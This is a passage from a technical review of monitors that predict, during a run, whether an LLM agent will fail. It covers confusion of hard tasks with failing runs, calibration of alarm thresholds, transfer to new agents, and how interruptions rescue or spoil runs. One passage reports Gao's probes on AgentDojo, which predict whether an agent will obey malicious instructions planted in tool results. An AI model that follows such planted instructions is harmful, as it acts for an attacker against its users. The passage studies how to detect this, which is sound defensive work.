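Ruan and colleagues' AUROC of 0.86 after a single round of interaction pools runs from different tasks, so it doesn't necessarily contradict these findings. TextCraft had 100 tasks with eight runs each, so at most 1% of the pairs of failed and successful runs could come from the same task. For WebShop, which had 200 tasks with four runs each, the limit is 0.5%. Testing the probes on new tasks doesn't remove the problem, because a probe can recognise difficulty in tasks it hasn't seen, as the bug-report predictor showed. Ruan and colleagues could have computed a within-task score from the repeated attempts but did not report one.

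Their probes may still have detected some failing runs. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose sharply between rounds 1 and 3. The task's difficulty didn't change, so the agent's actions could explain some of the increase. But the agent learns about the task as it reads search results, so its hidden states may reflect that difficulty more clearly by round 3. The agents were also small, and the LiveClawBench trend suggests that failures of weak agents are easier to predict.

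Wang and colleagues' coding monitor, FailFast, is more likely to recognise failing runs and not just hard tasks. It waits until step 20, by which time the SWE-agent predictors had also improved. It was also trained on test progress and on matched attempts at the same task, which should make it rely less on task difficulty.

Wang and colleagues measured FailFast by the share of failures it caught at a given false-positive rate. As the Django example shows, a predictor can also raise this share by recognising hard tasks. At a 15% false-positive rate on Qwen3.6-27B, removing the recent steps lowered the share by about 13 percentage points, to little more than the 40.7% that the step count alone caught. Some of those 13 points may still reflect the effect of task difficulty on the agent's behaviour, and a within-task AUROC would show how much.

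A monitor that mostly recognises hard tasks can still save money by abandoning hopeless ones, but a developer could often do that without watching the run. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' budget simulations, choosing tasks by difficulty was far more effective than stopping runs. Stopping runs began to help only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84.

### The same problem in reasoning models

Researchers who predict whether a language model's written reasoning will reach the right answer have the same difficulty telling a failing attempt from a hard question. This setting has no tools or outside events, only a question and a long text. Published AUROCs for probes of hidden states range from 0.79 to 0.95, sometimes from the first few words.

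*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) first measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an answer will be correct. Across 192,315 answers to mathematics problems by the model DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873. For 92% of the problems, that rate was based on only one other attempt.

Bulut then reconstructed an earlier study's probe, using 128 mathematics problems that a smaller model had attempted 256 times each. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849, close to the 0.84 in the original study. When Bulut scored the probe separately within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, its average AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed near chance at every checkpoint up to 512 tokens.

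The pooled score also dropped as the model wrote, to 0.586 by the 16th token and about 0.55 from the 32nd onwards. Bulut attributes the drop to the hidden state losing its trace of the question as the text grows. A probe that was detecting a failing attempt should get better with more text, as the agent monitors did on SWE-agent.

When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, three probes could predict an attempt's outcome after four tokens, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of these problems, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without working through the problem. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. Bulut ran this check after seeing the main results, and the probe experiments cover only one small model and one subject.

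*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports that AUROC falls sharply, across several models and benchmarks, when the comparison is between answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a stronger signal in models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Before the model had stated an answer, a probe distinguished right from wrong attempts at the same question with an AUROC of 0.74. The test had only 73 pairs of attempts, but even the low end of the 95% interval (0.64 to 0.83) is above what most agent monitors achieved in their first few turns.

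## Setting the alarm threshold and limiting false alarms

A monitor's precision depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 runs fail. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate raises an alarm on 40 of the failed runs and 95 of the successful ones, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct. If 500 of the runs had failed, the same monitor would raise 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be correct.

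The false-positive rate would have to drop to 4.2%, with no loss of recall, for half of the alarms to be right when 5% of runs fail. A stricter threshold usually lowers recall too, so developers often set the highest false-positive rate they can accept and then catch as many failures as that limit allows.

### False alarms add up over a run

Most monitors check a run many times, and one false alarm is enough to stop it. If each of 20 independent checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With a 5% chance per check, 23% of good runs get a false alarm within five checks, 40% within ten and 64% within 20 (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). Keeping the rate for the whole run at 5% over 20 independent checks would require a false-alarm chance of only 0.26% per check.

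Real checks on the same run are correlated, since a good run that looks bad at step 20 will often still look bad at step 23. With 20 checks that each have a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor could stop anywhere from 1% of good runs, if every check flagged the same ones, to 20%, if each check flagged different ones. Developers therefore have to measure the false alarm rate on whole runs, because they can't work it out from the rate per check.

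### Calibrating on a run's highest score

A monitor with a single threshold raises an alarm if a run's highest score reaches that threshold. A successful run with scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 gets a false alarm at any threshold up to 0.7, even though its last score was low. A developer can calibrate the threshold without any failed runs by collecting successful runs not used in training, recording the highest score of each, and picking a threshold that few of them reach.

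Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe two ways to decide how many is few enough. The looser one keeps the false-positive rate below a limit ε on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. If k of n successful runs reach the threshold, it requires

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 99 successful runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, up to four of those runs may reach the threshold. Some calibration sets will still produce a threshold that is too loose, because the rule controls only the average false-alarm rate.

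The stricter rule requires, say, 95% confidence that the threshold meets the limit. Under the exact binomial bound that Gao uses, at most one of the 99 runs may exceed the threshold. With fewer than 59 successful runs, no threshold can meet this rule for a 5% limit, because a monitor that wrongly stops 5% of good runs has a more than 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 58 good runs.

Ruan and colleagues compared an averaging rule with a strict one on their hidden-state probes. Both rules used one check at round 1 and aimed to keep 95% of successful runs. Over 20 random splits of the data, the averaging rule kept 93.3% of successes for Llama-3.2-3B and 94.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. The strict rule kept 96.6% to 97.7% for all three models but saved less computation.

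Both rules assume that new successful runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. The strict rule also needs the calibration runs to be independent, so ten attempts at one task provide less evidence than single attempts at ten tasks.

A monitor can meet a false-alarm limit and still catch nothing. Gao tested probes that predict whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will follow malicious instructions in tool results, using the AgentDojo benchmark. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with false alarms limited to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe runs, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few safe runs with the highest scores. If those runs score as high as the unsafe ones, the monitor can't separate them at that limit.

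### A separate gate for each round

Predictions usually improve as a run goes on, but stopping the run later saves less computation. A single threshold applies the same cutoff at every step. Ruan and colleagues therefore use a cascade, with a separate gate at each of the first six rounds. Each gate has its own probe and threshold, and a run continues only if it passes every gate.

Each gate gets a budget, which is the share of successful runs it must let through. To check whether a threshold meets the budget, the researchers count how many of the n successful calibration runs still in progress would pass. If k pass, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the gate's true pass rate is

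p_low = Beta⁻¹(0.05; k, n − k + 1)

The right-hand side is the 5% point of a beta distribution. p_low is the pass rate at which at least k of n runs would pass only 5% of the time. With 100 successful runs, a budget of 95% requires at least 99 to pass, since p_low is 95.3% with 99 passes and 93.8% with 98. The gate uses the lowest threshold that meets its budget.

The next step is to divide the losses among the gates. Two gates that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore simulate every combination of gate budgets on a separate set of tasks. Each gate can have a budget of 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%, where 100% turns the gate off, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. They keep the combinations whose success retention is at least two percentage points above the target, then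 choose the one that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, the cascade stops no runs.

They compared the cascade with the best single gate, chosen by the same search and using the same scores. The figures are the average shares of generated tokens saved at two targets for success retention:

| Tasks and model | Single gate, 90% | Cascade, 90% | Single gate, 95% | Cascade, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
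| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 25.8% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 10.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 8.0% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 1.1% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 3.8% | 41.5% |

The cascade saved more in every case. Its relative advantage was largest on WebShop with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, where the probes became informative only after the first round or two. Giving all six gates the same budget saved at most 8.3%, so most of the benefit comes from choosing how to divide the permitted losses among the gates.

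The cascade makes these savings under a 90% target, which allows it to stop one in ten runs that would have succeeded. If the probes mostly detect hard tasks, as the previous section suggests they might, the cascade could keep far fewer than 90% of the runs that would have succeeded on those tasks.

Average retention was within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every test, but individual results varied more. On TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, Ruan and colleagues repeated the search on 20 random splits for each of eight targets. Up to 12 of the 20 cascades fell below their target on new tasks without the two-point margin, compared with at most four with it.

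### Certifying the whole cascade

The search picks the best of 46,656 combinations on one set of tasks, so the winner's result is probably partly luck. For a formal guarantee, the developer has to freeze the chosen cascade, run it on fresh data and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound once for the cascade as a whole. The bound then holds no matter how many combinations the search tried. The savings in the table come from the margin rule, without this extra step.

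Certification takes a lot of successful runs. If the cascade lets all n of them finish, the bound is 0.05^(1/n), so certifying a retention of ρ requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln ρ

That comes to 149 successful runs for 98% and 299 for 99%, however good the predictor is. If the cascade wrongly stops one of them, the requirements rise to 236 and 473. An agent that succeeds in only 22% of its runs, as Qwen3-1.7B did on the household tasks of ALFWorld, would need about 670 runs to produce 149 successes.

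The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but Ruan and colleagues' data contain four to eight runs of each task. A certificate based on similar data would probably provide less than the stated 95% confidence. A developer could avoid this problem by using one run per task.

The cascade saves few tokens when successes are scarce or the signal is weak. For Qwen3-1.7B on ALFWorld, it saved only 2.4% of tokens at the 95% target.

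### Letting the evidence accumulate

A threshold on individual scores can be triggered by one bad step. *CURA*, by Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), describes a monitor that responds to sustained trouble instead. It watches agents that operate a desktop computer, and at each step it combines six signals, such as the number of tokens written and how unexpected the new screen is, into a score S. The score is positive when the step looks worse than usual for a successful run. The monitor then updates a running total:

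W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5)

Each step adds its score minus 0.5 to the running total, so scores of 1.5, 0.2 and 1.0 take the total from 0 to 1.0, then 0.7, then 1.2. A few ordinary steps bring it back to zero, while a series of bad ones raises it to the threshold. Kumar and colleagues calibrate that threshold on successful runs.

In a test of the CURA monitor on 361 desktop tasks, the agent failed 71. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the measured false alarm rate was 6.6%, and CURA caught 42.3% of the failures a median of 31 steps before the run ended. At those rates, the full set of tasks would produce about 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones. With a 20% limit, CURA caught 56% of failures, compared with 38% for an alarm based on the number of tokens used.

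*E-valuator* (2025) uses a sequential test, a statistical test that remains valid however often one checks the result. After each step, it estimates how many times likelier the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. If those ratios were exact, an alarm threshold of 20 would limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole of a successful run, and in general a threshold of 1/α would limit it to α. In practice, the developer has to estimate the ratios from past runs, and errors in them can push the false alarm rate above the limit. A second version of the method therefore calibrates its threshold on further successful runs.

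Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions of e-valuator with a single calibrated threshold. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved mathematics problems step by step while a separate model scored each step. Haiku solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 26%. The single threshold kept false alarms within the limit under both calibration rules, and so did the second version of e-valuator. The first version exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's answers.

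The single threshold with the stricter rule caught about as many wrong answers as the second version of e-valuator, and the looser rule caught more. Both rules raised alarms earlier, on average about halfway through the answer. That average covers only the wrong answers each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches additional failures late will look slower. Still, the results give a developer little reason to start with the more complicated method. The monitors in these experiments read written solutions and conversations, not runs of agents using tools, where scores may drift more over time.

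The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the step scores with Mistral's own token probabilities, the share of wrong answers caught at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to about 50%. In tests on harmful text, the monitors caught nearly everything when the scoring model had been trained for that task, but less than 80% when they used a general-purpose safety model.

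### Training a monitor with the limit built in

The methods described so far calibrate a predictor after training it. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit on false alarms part of the training. Its monitor, LeBet, uses yes-or-no rules such as "at least 8 repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps". A step counts as suspicious if any rule applies.

The training algorithm looks for rules that separate successful from failed runs by their share of suspicious steps. From step 50 onwards, it tracks the share so far and records the highest value in each successful run and the lowest in each failed one. It picks the rules that give the widest gap between the two groups, ignoring the worst 10% of successful runs and the 60% of failed runs that are hardest to recognise. With the best set, which had seven rules, the share never exceeded 68% in about 90% of the successful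 training runs and never fell below 88% in about 40% of the failed ones.

On a new run, LeBet treats each step as a bet that the run is failing. The stake starts at 1 and becomes

E_t = ∏ exp(λX_s) / (1 − p + p exp(λ))

The product runs over the steps s from 1 to t, and X_s is 1 if step s is suspicious and 0 otherwise. The reference share p is 0.78, halfway between 68% and 88%, and λ, which sets the size of the bets, is 0.328. Each suspicious step multiplies the stake by 1.065, and every other step multiplies it by 0.768. The stake grows only if more than about 81% of steps are suspicious. LeBet raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100, which takes 73 steps if every step is suspicious.

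Two of the test runs reached the threshold in this way. In one, the agent kept retrying an edit to text that was not in the file. The other was an attempt at django-10914, the bug that the agent in the previous section solved nine times out of ten. The agent had already changed the relevant setting, but its tests kept failing because it hadn't configured Django properly. LeBet stopped both runs at the same step, although the first would have failed and the second would have succeeded.

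Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software bugs, with an agent built on Ministral 3 8B. They used 180 runs for training and 120 for testing. LeBet stopped 29 of the 98 failed test runs and saved 34.5% of tokens. It also stopped 3 of the 22 successful runs, a false-positive rate of 13.6%, compared with 2.9% in training.

The threshold of 100 corresponds to a 1% chance of a false alarm, but that 1% covers only the betting step. Training also ignored the worst 10% of successful runs, so the theoretical limit is about 11% before allowing for sampling error. The proof assumes that new runs resemble the training runs and that swapping some training runs for others would barely change how the learned rules behave. The test included only 22 successful runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is about 3% to 35%, which is too wide to show whether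 the limit held.

Base rates also make LeBet's alarms look better than they are. Of its 32 alarms, 29 (91%) were right, but 82% of all test runs failed, so alarms on randomly chosen runs would have been right 82% of the time. The success rate among runs that LeBet did not stop rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19.

### New agents and new tasks

A calibrated threshold can exceed its false-alarm limit when a developer changes the model, the tools or the mix of tasks. If successful runs of the new agent score higher than the calibration runs did, the old threshold will stop more of them. In Gao's AgentDojo tests, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases. StopLoss and the SAFE-style robot monitor described earlier also exceeded their false-alarm targets.

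Alarm thresholds sometimes carry over to new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a robot monitor whose threshold changes during a run. Its developers calibrated the threshold on successful runs of familiar tasks, then used it on new tasks, where the calibration guarantee holds only approximately. Successful runs had similar scores on both, so the threshold still worked reasonably well. A developer can compare scores in the same way before reusing a threshold.

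Stated probabilities can also become unreliable. Shi and colleagues use held-out runs to adjust the estimates from EarlyEval, their decision-tree system, so that predictions given a 95% probability should come true about 95% of the time. On TerminalBench, when the training data excluded the tested agent's scaffold, predictions of success at the 0.95 threshold were right only 65.6% of the time, although few runs reached that threshold. Predictions of failure were right 92.7% of the time.

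*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested a version of EarlyEval without access to reference solutions on 4,989 SWE-bench Verified runs by ten models. Each model's runs were tested with a predictor trained on the other nine models, so the agent was always new to the predictor. At a threshold of 0.95, the predictors made 2,822 early predictions. Predictions of success were right 94.6% of the time, with an average confidence of 96.6%. Predictions of failure were right only 85.4% of the time, despite a similar average confidence of 96.1%.

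Of the 52 wrong predictions of failure, 25 were for Gemini 3 Pro. All of its runs in the data had succeeded, so every failure alarm for it was false, no matter how confident the predictor was.

To test whether differences in agents' success rates explained all of the errors, Cao adjusted the predictions using each agent's true success rate, which a developer would not know in advance. This reduced the overconfidence of failure predictions from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points, but predictions for some agents still had large errors. Cao also trained each predictor on eight agents and applied it to the other two, repeating this for every pair. Predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were overconfident by a median of 13.8 points, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 11.1 points.

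Most agents had smaller errors. The median difference between the two agents in a pair was 1.8 points for success predictions and 3.9 for failure predictions, below the 5 points that Cao had set in advance as a sign of a widespread problem. The average error across many agents can therefore be small even when the predictor is badly overconfident about one of them. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 increased the error for GPT-5 mini from about 11 points to 17.

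The same errors did not clearly appear on TerminalBench, but the data were limited. The predictor made no early predictions of success for GPT-5 mini there. Its 45 predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were overconfident by 6.2 points (95% interval: −10.9 to 25.6). The errors may be specific to one benchmark, and the audit doesn't establish what caused them.

Cao recommends checking a predictor on each new agent before using it to stop runs. A developer can do this by recording the alarms without acting on them, then recalibrating the threshold on the runs that succeed. This takes time, especially for an agent that changes often. In another of Gao's tests, on web tasks, the monitor had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. Even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29, so the monitor raised no alarms, despite an AUROC of 0.87.

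## What it costs to interrupt a running agent

Calibration limits how many good runs a monitor interrupts, but the harm from each interruption depends on how the agent reacts. Some agents carry on after a false alarm, while others abandon a correct answer. Even when the alarm is correct, the agent may still fail. Vasudev and colleagues measured both effects by having agents attempt the same tasks with and without interventions. Their monitor lowered one model's success rate by 26 percentage points despite an AUROC of 0.94.

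### Recovery, disruption and the break-even point

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks and, without a monitor, fails a share p of them. With the monitor, a share r of those failures become successes, and a share d of the original successes become failures. These are the recovery rate and the disruption rate. The monitor adds p·r·N successes and removes (1 − p)·d·N, so the success rate changes by

change = p·r − (1 − p)·d

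The change is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p·(r + d) > d, so interventions help only if

p > d / (r + d)

If the disruption and recovery rates are equal, interventions help overall only when the agent fails more than half of its tasks. If the disruption rate is three times the recovery rate, they help only when it fails more than 75%.

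Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld. Without interventions, the agent failed 89% of them. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. In 100 tasks, interventions would rescue about 10.7 of the 89 failures and spoil about 6.2 of the 11 successes, for a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points.

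With the same two rates, the monitor would lower the success rate of an agent that failed only 40% of its tasks by about 29 points. Out of every 100 tasks, interventions would rescue 4.8 of the 40 failures and spoil 33.6 of the 60 successes.

The two rates change with the tasks. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the same model failed 42 without interventions. Interventions corrected 7 of those failures and turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures, for a recovery rate of 17% and a disruption rate of 19%. The success rate fell by 4 points rather than 29. A developer therefore has to measure both rates on the tasks the agent will do. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks.

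A pilot that small gives only rough estimates. An agent that solves 10.7% of 50 tasks succeeds about five times per pass, so the ALFWorld disruption rate is based on very few runs. The conclusion depends more on the recovery rate. Halving it to 6% would turn the gain into a small loss, while the disruption rate could rise to 97% before the gain disappeared. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent failed 94% without interventions. At that failure rate, the pilot's rates predict a gain of about 8 points, but the best version of the monitor gained 2.8.

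The recovery and disruption rates also include luck. If an agent solves every task half the time, running it twice with no monitor would give recovery and disruption rates of 50% each. Luck produces as many recoveries as disruptions on average, so it doesn't bias the overall change in success, but it makes interventions seem to cause more of both than they do.

### Three agents on three benchmarks

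The monitor in these experiments is a critic, a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) that reads the run and predicts failure. It was trained on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA and on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web research and other tools. It raises an alarm when it predicts a chance of failure above 60%.

Vasudev and colleagues tried two interventions. A rollback undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again. A warning leaves the action in place but tells the agent that the critic predicts failure and asks it to reconsider. They ran each with raw and with calibrated scores, which makes four versions. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions.

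The table gives success rates without the monitor and the change with the best and worst of the four versions, averaged over two or three repetitions:

| Benchmark and agent | No monitor | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
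| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The only gains came on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed and so had few successes to lose. The critic's training data included no ALFWorld runs, so better prediction is unlikely to explain these gains. The largest gain, 2.8 points, is also smaller than the 4 points the experiment could reliably detect.

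MiniMax-M2.1's losses are much too large to be due to chance. It gave no answer in 3.3% of its HotPotQA runs without the monitor and in 46.1% with interventions. One interruption often led to another until the agent ran out of steps. This sometimes happened with Qwen-3-8B too. When asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, it had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at once. The critic raised an alarm, the agent started searching instead of answering, the search set off another alarm, and the run ended without an answer.

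With raw scores, MiniMax-M2.1 averaged 2.8 interventions per HotPotQA task, not many more than the other models. GLM-4.7 averaged 2.5. Yet rollbacks cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% and left GLM-4.7's unchanged at 70.3%. The difference must come mostly from how the two models respond to being interrupted.

The paper also reports recovery and disruption rates for each agent, pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA, but these are inconsistent with the success rates, which are the safer evidence. For GLM-4.7, the paper counts 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would mean a clear gain, but the model's success rate didn't improve on either benchmark.

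### Testing other explanations for the harm

A better critic might have done less damage, but making the critic larger didn't improve its predictions. Vasudev and colleagues trained four versions with 14 billion parameters, and the best had an AUROC of 0.927, slightly below the small critic's 0.936. They attribute this to a lack of varied training data. They didn't use the larger critics to intervene, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage those critics would have done.

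Changing the alarm threshold didn't remove the harm either. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 gave success rates between 43% and 54%, all below the 57% without a monitor.

The researchers also tried replacing the standard warning with a short explanation, written by the agent's own model, of what might be wrong. This raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its usual 57%, but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%. In another test, the agent was not told about the alarms. Qwen-3-8B should therefore have matched its usual 57%, but it scored 52%, so differences of a few points in these tests may be noise.

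The comparison with random interruptions is the most damaging for the critic. All of these results are for rollbacks on HotPotQA with Qwen-3-8B:

| When the monitor intervened | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's score passed 0.6 | 51.0% |
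| When the critic's score passed 0.7 | 54.0% |

Choosing the moments with the critic was only 2 points better than choosing them at random. One reason may be that the critic was less useful than its AUROC suggests. Its 1,372 test examples came from only 21 tasks, so a high AUROC could largely reflect differences in difficulty between those tasks.

Vasudev and colleagues found that in every HotPotQA run that an intervention spoiled, the agent would have finished correctly at step 0 or 1, so they recommend allowing no interventions before step 2. This seems sensible for questions that an agent can answer immediately, but on ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions removed the whole benefit. Qwen-3-8B's success rate was 4.3% with rollbacks and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 7.9% and 8.6% when early interventions were allowed.

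### How much perfect prediction would gain

With perfect prediction, the monitor would interrupt only runs that were going to fail. The disruption rate would be zero and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling on HotPotQA for calibrated rollbacks. They compared it with letting the agent make two complete attempts and always choosing the better one:

| Agent | No monitor | Perfect prediction | Perfect choice between two attempts |
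|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Perfect prediction would add 4.0 to 7.7 points, and perfect choice 6.7 to 11.0. (The paper's text gives up to 17 points for the second figure, but its table doesn't support that.) Even a flawless critic would leave most failures in place, because the agent seldom recovers after a rollback. Further gains would require a better intervention.

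Reaching the second ceiling requires a full extra run per task and a judge that is never wrong, but the critic made mistakes. In the few cases where only one of two attempts had succeeded, it picked the right one 7 out of 11 times for GLM-4.7 and 2 out of 8 times for Qwen-3-8B.

These experiments are a fair test of simple interventions. The researchers chose a rollback and a generic warning because developers would probably try them first, and they acknowledge that more specific corrections might disrupt fewer runs. However, all the agents used the same framework, smolagents, and GAIA contributed only 30 tasks. Many of the HotPotQA runs were also very short, and an agent that answers at step 0 has little in common with the calendar agent, which worked for 48 steps after its mistake.

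### Guidance that tells the agent something new

Other studies have found that guidance during a run can help. *Sentry*, the recovery system described earlier, gives the agent advice only after detecting a specific problem. It looks up to five lessons from earlier recoveries and uses them to guide the agent's next step. The researchers saved 200 runs at the moment of an intervention and continued each one twice, once with the guidance and once without. The guided run's final score was higher in 74 cases, lower in 25, and the same in 101.

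This is a cleaner test than repeating whole runs, because both versions start from the same point. Overall results also improved with *Sentry*. On a sample of 50 SWE-bench Lite bugs, an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B solved 20% without it and 30% with it. In the simulated shop WebShop, the agent's average reward rose from 0.170 to 0.468.

Part of that improvement came from Sentry prompting the agent for a valid action when it produced one that the environment couldn't execute. This repair has almost no risk because the invalid action would have failed anyway. Without this repair, the WebShop reward was 0.297. When the researchers instead removed the check for whether guidance was needed, the reward fell to 0.136, below that of the unassisted agent, so the same kind of advice helped or harmed depending on when the agent received it.

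*FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) separated the content of the guidance from the interruption. Agarwal and Jain studied failed command-line runs and wrote rules for recurring mistakes. In one, the agent starts a server, checks that it works and declares the task finished, but the server shuts down when the agent's session ends. If the agent tries to stop without having dealt with this, the rule tells it to restart the server in a separate session and test it again.

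The main experiment covered 14 tasks to which the rules applied, with two attempts per task under each of five conditions. The agent, GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the targeted instructions and 11 without them. It succeeded in 10 when given generic review messages at the same moments, 11 when told to verify its work, and 12 when told to reconsider. It did what the rule was meant to achieve in 22 of 24 attempts with the targeted instructions, compared with 11 to 14 in the other conditions. This suggests that the content of the instructions made the difference.

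The rules seem to have disrupted few good runs. In a test on 87 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56 on both attempts without the rules, and 55 of those 56 on both attempts with them. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 48 on both attempts without the rules, and 40 of those 48 on both attempts with them. Some of Terra's losses would probably have happened anyway, since agents don't solve the same tasks every time.

Agarwal and Jain founded the company that sells the software behind the rules, and they tested the rules on tasks from the same collection they had used to write them. The main comparison, between targeted and generic messages, had a p-value of 0.061, so the difference could be due to chance. The approach works only for failures that someone has already seen and understood. A rule about servers would not have helped the calendar agent, although a rule to check the time zone before editing conversion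 code might have.

*SkillSentry* (2026) also derives guidance from successful and failed runs and combines it with a task's written instructions. It reports a 24.1% improvement in the average success rate. Giving the guidance at the relevant step raised success more than putting all of it in the agent's initial instructions did.

The recovery and disruption rates explain why these results differ from those of Vasudev and colleagues. Few failing runs recover when the agent is told only that it will probably fail, because it doesn't learn what to change, as it would from a warning that its server will shut down. Specific rules also trigger only when a particular problem is visible, so they are less likely to interrupt an agent that already has the right answer. If an agent fails 40% of its tasks, a recovery rate of 30% and a disruption rate of 5% would give a gain of 9 percentage points, and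 interrupting would break even at a failure rate of only 14%.

The benefit of interrupting an agent also depends on how often it fails. Sentry's agent failed 80% of its coding tasks when it worked alone, so interruptions could rescue many more runs than they could spoil. The benefit might be smaller for an agent that usually succeeds.

### Guidance that aims at the wrong target

Specific guidance can still fail if it rewards the wrong thing. In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan (2026) trained a process reward model, which scores individual steps instead of the final result. At each step, the model scored several possible actions and the coding agent took the highest-scoring one. The training scores came from rules of thumb, such as whether an action opened a relevant file, ran without errors or avoided repetition.

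On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the guidance cut the average run from 15.2 steps to 12.2, but the agent solved 51 tasks instead of 57. The guidance also raised the cost per task from $0.029 to $0.053. The six-task difference could be chance. But the average score was almost the same for solved tasks (0.489) as for unsolved ones (0.482), so the agent was choosing actions by a measure that had little to do with solving the task.

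The evidence from everyday use is positive but doesn't include task success. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that looks for problems such as loops, failed tool calls and ignored instructions, then adds advice to the agent's conversation. In a 15-day experiment with the system switched on for half of live traffic, it reduced tokens per session by 5.3% and the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2%.

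Nanda and colleagues also report that agents recovered in 91% of the runs with a single intervention. A language model judged whether each agent had recovered, which meant only that it stopped the unwanted behaviour and made progress. There was no comparison group, so the 91% includes agents that would have recovered without advice. In a separate test with a comparison group, the system found problems in 15.1% of its checks when it gave advice and 18.6% when it only monitored the agents. The advice evidently helped, but much less than the 91% figure might lead readers to expect.

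### Errors that agents fix themselves

If an agent would have recovered on its own, interrupting it can't rescue the run but can still disrupt it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs by agents that used websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of the errors, or 52%, without help. Half of the corrections took no more than two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78.

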